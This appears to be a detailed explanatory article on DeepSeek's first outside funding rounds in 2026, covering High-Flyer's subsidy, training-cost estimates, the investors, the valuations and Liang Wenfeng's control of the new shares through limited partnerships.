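# DeepSeek's first outside funding rounds, 2026

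## DeepSeek before 2026 and why it took no outside money

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence laboratory in Hangzhou, China, best known for its open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and his fund, High-Flyer, funded it for almost three years. In June 2026 DeepSeek took money from outsiders for the first time. The first round raised about 51 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it reportedly from Liang himself. A second round, reported closed in October, raised about 105.5 billion yuan more, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), an article on a Hangzhou news site. Taking outside money was a reversal for Liang, who had told an interviewer two years earlier that money was never DeepSeek's problem. Before that, he had found venture investors too eager for products and profits to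 suit a laboratory that put research first.

Very little of this information comes from DeepSeek. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the company had still revealed no details of the second round when the new investors' names appeared in China's public business register in November. The register lists owners and their shares, but not what they paid. The totals come from the press. Li (2026) put the first round at more than 50 billion yuan (about 7.4 billion dollars) when it closed, in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, and news reports on 30 October gave the figure for the second.

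### Where the money came from

Liang, the son of a primary school teacher from the southern city of Zhanjiang, studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University and began trading Chinese shares with two former classmates in 2008. After trying several approaches, they settled in 2015 on quantitative, or "quant", investing, which means using statistical models to choose what to buy and sell, and founded High-Flyer that year. According to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund*, a January 2025 profile, they first tried machine learning in 2016 and built it into the firm's products in 2018.

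Much of the money in a hedge fund belongs to its clients. The management firm earns fees, typically a small percentage of the assets every year plus a share of any gains. Whatever remains after salaries and other costs belongs to the firm's owners, who can spend it as they like. Baptista reported for Reuters in early 2025 that, according to Chinese corporate records, Liang owned 55% of High-Flyer and held 99% of the votes, so he could decide more or less alone to spend the firm's fees on AI chips.

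The size of those fees depends on how much money High-Flyer managed, and estimates differ. Bloomberg put the 2021 peak at more than 90 billion yuan, while *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese outlet Waves, put it at over 100 billion. Late in 2021, after record losses at some funds, the firm apologised to investors, told them its AI had mistimed trades, and stopped accepting new money. Bloomberg reported that assets had fallen to around 60 billion yuan by January 2025. A month later, a member of High-Flyer's marketing department put the figure at just over 20 billion, according to Yicai Global (2025).

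Bloomberg's figure of 60 billion yuan looks more accurate than the marketing employee's 20 billion. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) put assets at more than 70 billion yuan in January 2026, after a year in which High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average, according to the data firm PaiPaiWang. At that rate, 20 billion yuan would have grown to only about 31 billion, and reaching 70 billion would have taken a large amount of new money in funds that had closed to outsiders years before. Sixty billion would have grown to about 94 billion, and client withdrawals could account for the difference. Perhaps the marketing employee was counting only some of the products.

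Li Minghong, an investment director at a Shanghai fund company, told Bloomberg that High-Flyer could have taken in more than 700 million dollars in 2025, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% share of the gains. This is an outsider's rough estimate of revenue, before costs, in an exceptionally good year. Li concluded that Liang now had more money for staff and computing power, yet DeepSeek was taking outside money five months later.

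### Chips first, then a laboratory

High-Flyer was buying graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, years before it had a language model to train. Liang told 于 that the firm went from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually 10,000. Most of them were bought for two computing clusters. The first, which began work in 2020, had 1,100 Nvidia chips and cost 200 million yuan. The second, finished a year later, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. Baptista found these figures on High-Flyer's website and in its social media posts.

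*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), written by the engineers who built the second cluster, confirms that it had 10,000 A100s and explains how they kept the price down. They used the version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot, instead of Nvidia's ready-made DGX machines, and wrote their own software to make up for the slower connections between chips. By their account, the cluster had 80% of the DGX's performance, used less than 60% of the power, and cost about half as much to build. DeepSeek's later reputation for getting a lot out of limited hardware grew out of this work.

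Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for quantitative trading alone. He attributed the purchase to curiosity about what AI could do, and compared it to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and someone at home is eager to play. One business partner remembered a nerdy man with a terrible haircut talking about a 10,000-chip cluster, and admitted to not taking him seriously (Fortune, 2025, citing the Financial Times).

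High-Flyer already had its chips when the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022. A few months later, ChatGPT set off a rush to build language models. Waves cited a count of no more than five Chinese companies with over 10,000 GPUs at that time. Apart from High-Flyer, those it mentioned were big technology companies.

High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek in May. The company entered the business register in July, according to *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. High-Flyer lent it some of its first staff. The register lists only 4 insured employees for 2023 and 46 for 2025, which is surely too few for the whole laboratory. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted about 150 people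 in January 2025. Other companies in Liang's group probably employed the rest. The analysis also repeated an allegation that DeepSeek offered promising candidates more than 1.3 million dollars, so even a small team's wage bill was not trivial.

DeepSeek's prices left little money for research. Liang said in 2024 that it priced access to its models slightly above cost, while Patel and colleagues thought it charged no more than cost. The research was also expensive by design. Liang described a laboratory in which anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without asking for approval. High-Flyer's research budget covered the difference. Nobody outside the company knows how large that subsidy was, and Baptista could not estimate it from High-Flyer's public records.

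### What Liang said about investors

Liang rarely speaks in public. His two long interviews with Waves (暗涌 in Chinese), which belongs to the business publisher 36Kr, are the best evidence of why DeepSeek had no outside shareholders. The 2023 interview does not show that he turned investors away on principle, although people often cite both interviews as evidence that he did.

When 于 asked in May 2023 where the research money would come from, Liang named High-Flyer's research budget first. He added that the firm gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity every year and could redirect some of that if it had to. Asked how he could compete in a business that supposedly took 300 million dollars to enter, he said that DeepSeek was talking to different possible funders, but that many venture capitalists had doubts about paying for research. He said they "have the need to exit", in the English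 translation, and wanted commercial products as soon as possible.

An exit is when an investor turns shares into cash by selling them to another buyer or on a stock exchange. A typical venture fund has to return money to its own backers within a set number of years, so it needs its companies to become saleable by then. Liang instead proposed that DeepSeek would publish most of its results, build no applications for the time being, and try both to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and to understand intelligence. When asked for the business case, he said there probably wasn't one, since basic research earns a very low return. He thought OpenAI's early backers had also invested without thinking about returns.

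So in 2023 he was looking for investors who would wait for returns, and he didn't expect to find them. Investors were also reluctant, according to Patel and colleagues, who write that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outsiders saw no business model.

By July 2024 Liang's answer had changed. DeepSeek had just released its V2 model at a price so low that China's largest technology companies cut their own prices, and it was the only one of the country's seven leading model start-ups that had never raised capital. Waves asked about financing plans, mentioning press reports of a possible stock-market listing. Liang replied that there were none in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in the translation by ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

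The Chinese text that 暗涌 published supports this. It also includes the words for "in the short term", which retellings often omit. Liang ruled out raising money soon, but not later.

A second line from that interview was translated less accurately. Waves suggested that building human-level AI might require alliances that would bring in larger sums, and in ChinaTalk's translation Liang answers that more investments do not equal more innovation. The Chinese claim is softer. It includes 不一定, "not necessarily", and the word translated as "investments" (投入) covers effort and spending of any kind, whether or not it comes from investors. Liang argued that otherwise the big companies would already have done all the innovating. That is a fair reason to doubt that money is enough, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can do without it.

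The point about chips is stronger. If a Chinese company cannot legally buy the best processors, more money does not help. Liang thought Chinese laboratories also needed more compute than foreign ones. He estimated that the best Chinese work lagged the best foreign work by a factor of two in model design and training, and by another factor of two in data efficiency, so a Chinese team might need four times the compute for the same result. Much of DeepSeek's research went into closing that gap. Still, the export ban covered only certain chips, and weaker ones remained on sale. Buying them in large numbers took a lot of money, and in 2024 Liang evidently believed that High-Flyer had enough.

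Liang was also relaxed about hiring. When Waves asked how a company that avoided fundraising and publicity could be the first choice for good researchers, he answered that the best people want to work on the hardest problems. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, a transcript that circulated in 2026 and that neither he nor the company has confirmed, he tells investors that none of DeepSeek's first few dozen people joined to get rich or with a public listing in mind.

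### The 5.6 million dollar model

In early 2025 many people believed that DeepSeek could build a leading model for only a few million dollars, which would have been enough to explain its lack of interest in investors. DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January, and a week later Nvidia and other chip companies lost close to a trillion dollars in market value. Much of the alarm was based on a single cost figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model R1 was built on.

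DeepSeek's researchers calculated the number by multiplying the total hours their chips spent training V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower links between chips.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
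| Context extension (handling longer inputs) | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (learning to respond usefully) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported chip hours are believable. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and reported needing 180,000 chip hours per trillion, which gives the 2.664 million in the table. With 2,048 chips running continuously, that takes a little under two months. General formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The formulas give a lower dollar figure, $2.9 million, only because they use a lower price for computing.

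DeepSeek said in the same paper that the 5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what it was doing. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering and cleaning data. Its rental price for chips is a convention, since DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres and somebody had to buy the chips first. It also excludes the several months a team spent on V2 getting multi-head latent attention to work, a way of compressing the model's working memory that later helped make V3 cheap to run.

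Later reports show how large the costs left out of DeepSeek's figure can be. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an American open model, cites that figure as an example of a single dollar number and instead gives elapsed time. It counts 56 days on 1,024 chips, including evaluations, parallel runs to compare settings, and days lost to an unstable cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. If DeepSeek fell in the same range, V3's 5.6 million dollar final run would imply roughly 25 to 58 million dollars of such spending in total. That is only an illustration, since the percentages cover a year of models at each company and DeepSeek has never published its own.

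Patel and colleagues made the most serious estimate at the time of DeepSeek's total spending. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate them. They were more confident of a lower bound, writing that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

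These are estimates by specialists in the chip trade, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. They also fit poorly with the other evidence. The two clusters that High-Flyer has publicly described cost 1.2 billion yuan together, or about 165 million dollars. Servers worth 1.6 billion dollars would have cost more than twice what Li Minghong thought High-Flyer took in during 2025, an unusually good year for the fund. High-Flyer may have earned far more in its boom than outsiders know, or the estimate may be too high. High-Flyer also used some of the hardware for trading, since the two companies shared it. The lower bound, though still about ninety times the famous number, is more consistent with what a fund of that size could afford.

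DeepSeek later gave an even smaller figure in a *Nature* paper, putting the cost of training R1 at $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, as ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported. This covered only the last step, since R1 started from the finished V3.

The final training runs were cheap, but the laboratory was expensive to run. DeepSeek could do without outside investors because a rich owner was covering costs that never appeared in its papers.

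### What a company gives up when it raises money

In March 2025, DeepSeek was famous and investors were keen to buy in, but Liang was still holding off, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025). He owned 84% of the company, and people with ties to High-Flyer owned the rest. Selling new shares would reduce those percentages by an amount that depends on the share price.

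Suppose a founder owns all 100 shares of a small robotics firm. An investor offers 20 million yuan, and the two agree that the firm is worth 80 million before the investment, which is its pre-money valuation. The investment raises the firm's value to 100 million, its post-money valuation. The investor has supplied 20 million of that and so should own 20%. The firm therefore issues 25 new shares, which are 20% of the new total of 125.

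The founder still has 100 shares, but they now make up 80% of the firm instead of all of it, which is called dilution. On paper, the founder has lost no money, because 80% of 100 million is the same 80 million as before. But the founder now has a smaller part of any future profits and, unless the parties agree otherwise, of the votes. A higher price reduces the dilution. If the two had agreed on a value of 180 million before the investment, the same 20 million would have bought only 10%.

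A founder can also invest in the round, as Liang reportedly did in June 2026. If the robotics firm's founder supplied 8 of the 20 million, the founder would get 8 of the 20 percentage points on sale and end up with 88% of the firm.

Registered capital is the nominal amount that a Chinese company records with the state. It fixes each owner's share without revealing the price paid. If the robotics firm had registered capital of 1 million yuan, the investor's arrival would raise it to 1.25 million, and anyone reading the register could work out the 20% stake but not the 20 million yuan paid for it. DeepSeek's registered capital was 1 million yuan in 2023. After two rounds that together raised about 156.5 billion yuan, it was 19.9 million, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, a Chinese news item from November 2026.

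Nearly all the outside money DeepSeek accepted in 2026 came through limited partnerships that Liang controls. In a limited partnership, limited partners supply the money and a general partner makes the decisions, so investors can own part of a company without voting on how to run it.

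## April to June 2026: why DeepSeek began to seek investors

On 17 April 2026 the American technology news site The Information, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek was talking to outside investors for the first time and wanted to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Two months later DeepSeek closed a round about 25 times that size, at roughly five times the valuation.

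Nobody involved has described the talks on the record. Accounts of them come from journalists quoting unnamed people, mainly at The Information, the Financial Times (*DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*) and Reuters (*DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round*, 2026).

| Date | Outlet | Unnamed people cited | Amount sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
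| 17 April | The Information | Five | At least $300 million | At least $10 billion |
| 22 April | The Information | Four (one for the valuation) | Not given | More than $20 billion |
| 6 May | Financial Times | Four | Not given | About $45 billion |
| 8 May | The Information | Two | Up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) | Not given |
| 3 June | Reuters | Number not given | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 350–400 billion yuan ($52–59 billion), post-money |

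Some reports that seemed to confirm the story only repeated earlier reporting. Singh (2026), in *Tencent, Alibaba in talks to invest in DeepSeek*, relayed the 22 April story for Reuters and noted that the agency could not verify it. Bloomberg likewise relayed the Financial Times report on 6 May. By June, though, Reuters and Bloomberg each had their own sources, and their figures agreed. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) added that investors had begun that week to sign term sheets, which outline a deal before the final contract.

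Reuters also published the first detailed account of who would invest and how much. Liang had committed 20 billion yuan of his own money. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, was considering 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state's National AI fund, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com were in final talks, and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith were also possible investors. DeepSeek wanted fewer than ten investors.

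Most of the increase in DeepSeek's valuation came between 17 April and 6 May. The later rise to more than 50 billion dollars mostly reflects the inclusion of new money. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) gave the 45 billion as a pre-money figure, and adding 7.4 billion of new money makes 52.4 billion, the bottom of Reuters' range.

TMTPost also put the size of the round at 70 billion yuan (10 billion dollars), more than DeepSeek finally raised. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* cites Bloomberg for the same round size, but then gives 70 billion yuan as the valuation. That can't be right for late May, since it would have put the valuation back where it started in April.

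At the terms first reported, 300 million dollars would have bought about 3% of DeepSeek. The 30 billion yuan that outsiders were to supply in June would buy between 7.5% and 8.6% at Reuters' valuations. So at some point in the spring, Liang decided to sell two or three times as much of the company as he had planned, at a higher valuation.

However, DeepSeek was reluctant when Tencent proposed taking a stake of up to 20%, according to a Bloomberg report of 24 April relayed by the news aggregator Claw Times. In June, Tencent was considering an investment of 10 billion yuan, which would buy less than 3%.

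### What became of Alibaba and the Big Fund

Earlier in the year, DeepSeek had quickly denied a rumour that Alibaba wanted to invest, according to *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In April, four sources told The Information that Alibaba and Tencent were in talks to invest. TMTPost still named both as lead investors on 22 May, but Reuters did not include Alibaba in its list on 3 June.

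No well-sourced report explains why. The newsletter China AI Dispatch wrote that Alibaba was "reportedly turned away" but did not say who had reported it. Either side could have changed its mind. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models, which Reuters said it was prioritising, whereas Tencent's Hunyuan models trailed the market leaders and Tencent had more to gain from a partner. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, the unconfirmed transcript of an investor meeting, Liang says that he chose investors carefully for shared interests and lack of hostility towards DeepSeek, and lists Alibaba among his competitors. His remarks would be consistent with DeepSeek having turned Alibaba away, but are far from proof that it did.

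The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. It raised 47 billion dollars for its third phase in 2024, and its holdings include SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The Financial Times' four sources said the fund wanted to lead the DeepSeek round, which would have been its first publicly known investment in a Chinese developer of language models.

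The Big Fund did not lead the round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported after the closing that Liang himself was the largest backer. State money came in through the National AI fund, whose main backer is the Big Fund. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, put the contribution at 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round. The Big Fund may have stepped back in favour of the newer fund, or some of the people talking to reporters in May may not have distinguished between the two.

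### What Liang told investors in May

In May, Liang met prospective investors online. According to The Next Web's summary of a 22 May Bloomberg report, he named artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, as a primary goal. He also said that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models and would not chase short-term revenue. One of Jiang's sources remembered Liang saying that DeepSeek would do anything relevant to making models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

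The leaked transcript has far more detail. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that it went viral in July and that Bloomberg could not authenticate it. Their sources said that Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors during the first round, which suggests that the transcript was not entirely made up. The transcript's main points also match what Bloomberg and Jiang had published weeks earlier. Its names and numbers are less reliable, because the text reads like speech-recognition output and many words are obviously wrong.

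In the transcript, Liang describes progress in AI as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The step in 2026 was agents, which carry out multi-stage tasks with little supervision. The next would be continual learning. Liang says that after two months at a company, a new employee knows who "Xiao Wang" is when the boss asks for him, while an AI model needs to be told Xiao Wang's job, where he sits and how to approach him. A model that could learn on the job could replace the employee. It could also help design its own successor, and Liang expects progress to speed up from there. He puts robots last because by then AI could do most of the work of developing them.

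Liang also used this staircase to decide what DeepSeek would not pursue. He ruled out 3D generation, video generation and, for now, "world models", which learn to simulate how an environment behaves. He called video generation a good business that has little to do with how intelligent a model can become. He planned to add image understanding to later versions of DeepSeek's V4 model, but only as a component. He did not want to build a "super app" or turn DeepSeek into the next ByteDance or Tencent. Specialised agents for finance or medicine would come after a general one, and coding would come first. He also hoped to avoid designing chips if he could buy them at a reasonable price.

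Someone at the fundraising meeting asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of the capital markets. He answered that he wanted both, according to The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. He said that if technical progress stopped tomorrow, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling access to its models, and that this would be enough to support a listed company. In 2023 he had told Waves that there was probably no business case at all. By 2026 he had a business case in selling model access, though he treated it as a fallback.

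### A share price for the staff

According to the Financial Times, Liang at first wanted to raise only a nominal sum, to put a value on staff stock options and stop competitors from poaching his employees. An unnamed industry insider gave Liu the same explanation three days after the first report, and thought the move had come "too late".

A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If a researcher can buy shares at 10 yuan each and an outside investor has just paid 100 yuan a share, each option is worth about 90 yuan. If no outsider has ever bought shares, the 100 yuan is only the company's own estimate, and a researcher comparing the options with a rival's offer has good reason to discount it. The discount matters because, as the Financial Times noted, options typically make up most of an AI researcher's pay. Two of DeepSeek's rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, had shares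 trading in Hong Kong, so their share prices were public.

The size of the original request is the best evidence for this explanation. DeepSeek sought 300 million dollars, about 2 billion yuan at the time, and Liang reportedly put ten times that amount into the round himself in June. He hardly needed outside investors' money to buy chips, but his own money couldn't establish what an independent buyer would pay for a stake in the company.

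Researchers really were leaving. Liu names four, though the evidence is better for some than for others:

- Luo Fuli, a key contributor to the design of DeepSeek-V2, joined the phone and car maker Xiaomi in November 2025.
- Guo Daya reportedly joined Seed, the AI research group at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- Ruan Chong, who had worked on models that handle images as well as text, went to DeepRoute.ai, a developer of driving software.
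- Wei Haoran, a core author of the DeepSeek-OCR models for reading documents, was rumoured to be joining a large technology company, which Liu does not identify.

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly seeks outside funding for the first time*, which summarises The Information's first report, also reports that Luo went to Xiaomi and Guo to ByteDance. Liu's article is the only source for Ruan's move. Liu also cites industry estimates that rivals were offering at least double DeepSeek's pay.

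Four people is a small number for a laboratory that SemiAnalysis estimated had about 150 staff in early 2025. Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek loses fewer people than its peers, but he calls the team's stability the company's greatest core interest, perhaps its only one, and the one thing he cannot compromise on. He says DeepSeek will reach AGI sooner or later if everyone stays. He adds that the funding round has largely removed the risk of people leaving, because employees now hold options worth a lot of money.

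Later in the same meeting he predicts that the general shortage of AI talent will pass, as shortages of web developers and airline pilots did. The two remarks are compatible, because China could train plenty of new researchers while DeepSeek lost the few who knew how its models worked.

Selling new shares to investors does not give employees cash. For that, they need a buyer for their own shares or a stock-market listing. But the round did give them a credible valuation for their shares, which they had lacked before.

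### V4 and the competition

Market observers quoted in Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 23)* (2026) linked the fundraising to the departures and to delays with V4. The Information had written on 9 January that V4 would probably appear in the coming weeks, but on 3 April it was still weeks away. DIGITIMES Asia's *DeepSeek reportedly weighs first external fundraising as AI competition intensifies* attributed the delays to difficult engineering and the work of making the model run on Huawei's chips.

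DeepSeek released a preview of V4 at the end of April in two open versions. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and V4-Flash has 284 billion. The company said that V4 redefined the state of the art for open models. Reuters wrote that V4 ranked behind the best models from some American and Chinese competitors in independent evaluations. A person considering an investment told the Financial Times that its coding ability was among the best in China. In the transcript, Liang calls the released version rough and says many of its abilities need more time.

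A disappointing V4 is unlikely to have forced DeepSeek to seek money. The talks began before anyone outside the company could test the model, and its release does not seem to have put investors off, since the reported valuation rose from more than 20 billion dollars to about 45 billion in the two weeks around it.

Prices elsewhere in the industry probably mattered more. Jiang compared DeepSeek with three other Chinese developers of language models as of 17 June:

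| Company | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) | $95 billion | Hong Kong market value |
| DeepSeek | $59.2 billion | First round, post-money |
| Moonshot | $30 billion | Private valuation |
| MiniMax | $17.7 billion | Hong Kong market value |

The Financial Times had valued Zhipu at 52 billion dollars in early May, and Claw Times had put MiniMax at around 40 billion in late April. Within two months, one company had almost doubled in value and the other had lost more than half. Claw Times wrote that the early figure of 20 billion for DeepSeek was benchmarked against listed rivals, but valuations this volatile were an unreliable basis for comparison.

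It is less clear that Liang was worried about losing customers to these companies. DeepSeek had little revenue to lose. The Information reported in August that it had taken in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which implies about 48 million yuan (7 million dollars) for that year. Liang told investors that serving consumers and businesses was a by-product of the work on AGI. He also offered to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's results.

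ByteDance could hurt DeepSeek by hiring its researchers. DeepSeek also relied on its founder's hedge fund for money, while ByteDance and Alibaba could pay for computing out of large, established businesses, and Zhipu and MiniMax could sell shares to the public.

### Compute and the shock of Mythos

An AI entrepreneur told Liu that Liang could not keep covering DeepSeek's costs from his hedge fund forever. Reuters reported that the industry had moved from chatbots to agents, which need much more computing power. The Next Web wrote that DeepSeek's training runs had become too expensive for even a profitable hedge fund to finance, but it gave no figures.

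Others doubted that DeepSeek needed money so urgently. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* described the company as under no obvious financial pressure. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a managing director at the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, told Reuters that DeepSeek had no reason to match American computing budgets when export bans kept it from buying the best American chips. Liang had made a similar argument in 2024, when he said that money had never been the problem.

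By May 2026 he had changed the argument, if the transcript is accurate. He still says at one point that money is certainly not a problem, but he attributes the gap with the United States almost entirely to a shortage of computing power. He says chips are hard to buy in China and adds a new cause, that Chinese companies invest less capital.

He also estimates that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting the research that has to come first. He says DeepSeek could not afford such a model even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan. The money would pay for more experiments at the current size and perhaps for a model a few times larger.

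On 26 June, after the round had closed, The Information reported that Liang had changed his mind about seeking investors in April because the American company Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The report cited three people familiar with his thinking. Liang concluded that competing with such models would take far more data and computing power, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026).

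The dates leave just enough time for Mythos to have changed Liang's mind about seeking investors. Mythos was public by 10 April, when *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) discussed it, and a week later The Information already had five sources on DeepSeek's talks. It is harder to explain why Liang, if alarmed by Mythos, would ask for only 300 million dollars, when by his own account 50 billion yuan would not buy a model of the largest American size.

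The transcript may refer to Mythos. An investor asks about catching up with "MILES", as the Chinese text has it, and about reaching an "Office" level and a "MIS" level. The exchange would make more sense if these were misheard names of Anthropic models, Opus and Mythos, though The Low Down's translators took "MILES" and "MIS" for DeepSeek's own training software. If so, Liang told investors that he was fairly certain of reaching the level of Opus, and that Mythos was a goal he could not promise to reach.

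Mythos and the cost of compute therefore explain the size of the final round better than they explain the decision to seek investors. A person considering an investment similarly told the Financial Times during the talks that Liang might raise more than he had intended, now that DeepSeek's valuation had risen so far, and keep the money for computing capacity. Two days later The Information reported the new target of up to 50 billion yuan.

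## The June 2026 round: who paid and on what terms

On 16 June 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek had closed its first round, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Liang had put in 20 billion yuan. Almost all the other investors had put their money into a partnership he manages, which gave them no votes in DeepSeek and barred them from selling for five years. Neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed the report, according to NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). A month later, however, the new shareholders appeared in the business register, and their stakes closely match the sums unnamed sources had given reporters.

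### Who paid

DeepSeek had two new shareholders in July. Hangzhou Chengli, the holding partnership for the first round, held about 8.52% of the company, and the National AI fund held about 0.28%. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026), published by the Chinese financial outlet *STAR Market Daily* (科创板日报), gives the partners and their stakes in the partnership, as listed in its filing.

Tencent holds just over a third of the partnership. If it paid the 10 billion yuan that the press reported, the whole partnership raised about 30 billion, or about 300 million per percentage point. Applying that rate to the other partners' shares gives an estimate of what each paid. Most of the reported sums below come from 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet that relayed the anonymous account in *DeepSeek首次融资落地*.

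| Investor | Reported sum (billion yuan) | Share of Hangzhou Chengli | Sum implied by that share (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None listed | – |
| Tencent | 10 | Just over 33% | 10 (assumed) |
| CATL | 5 | 11.7%, plus 5% through Puquan Capital | 5 |
| JD.com | 3 | About 10% | 3 |
| NetEase | 3 | About 10% | 3 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | About 10% | 3 |
| Monolith | 3 | 9.7% | 2.9 |
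| Loyal Valley Capital | – | 5% | 1.5 |
| Shixiang | – | 5% | 1.5 |
| National AI fund | About 1 | None (holds DeepSeek shares directly) | – |

These sums add up to 51 billion yuan, the total that 郑 gave. About 31 billion of it was outside money, 30 billion through the partnership and 1 billion from the National AI fund. CATL's 5 billion seems to combine 3.5 billion of its own with 1.5 billion from Puquan, an investment firm linked to it. Monolith's 2.9 billion is about the size of a fund it set up in May, according to 韦 (2026) in *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局*, an article for the venture capital news service ChinaVenture. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026) relayed a lower figure from the Wall Street Journal of more than 6.7 billion dollars, or about 45 billion yuan, which does not rule out 51 billion.

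Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to find in the filings. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan in April to 16.45 million in July, and new shares held by Hangzhou Chengli and the National AI fund account for the whole increase. At the price the outsiders paid, his investment should have bought him between 5% and 6% of the company.

Liang may have bought his shares earlier. In April he alone paid for an increase in registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, which lifted his direct stake from 1% to 34%, as Liu Xiaojie reported for Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*. Alternatively, he may have promised the money for later, or given it to DeepSeek without taking new shares. Twenty billion yuan is a very large sum even for him, about four times what Li Minghong thought High-Flyer could have taken in during 2025.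 But Jiang and Reuters also reported the figure, so he probably did commit the money, though it is unknown whether he has paid it.

### How Liang votes the investors' shares

The control structure has four steps:

1. An investor such as Tencent pays its money into Hangzhou Chengli and becomes a limited partner.
2. Hangzhou Chengli buys new DeepSeek shares. The partnership is now the shareholder, and Tencent's name does not appear on DeepSeek's list of owners.
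3. When DeepSeek's shareholders vote, the partnership has votes for its 8.52%. Its general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce, casts them.
4. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, so he decides how it votes.

Tencent owns nearly 3% of DeepSeek through the partnership. If DeepSeek pays a dividend, or the partnership sells its shares at a profit, Tencent can expect a proportional part of the money. Liang votes those shares as he chooses.

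Liang needs almost no money in the partnership to do this, as the filings for the second round show. Before investors joined Hangzhou Chengyan, the second holding partnership, Hangzhou Chengce had supplied 5,000 of its 6,000 yuan in registered contributions, or 83.33%. When 31 investors came in, Chengce's share fell to 0.0001% but it stayed in charge, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). That share is about what 5,000 yuan would now represent, and through it Liang votes more than 17% of DeepSeek.

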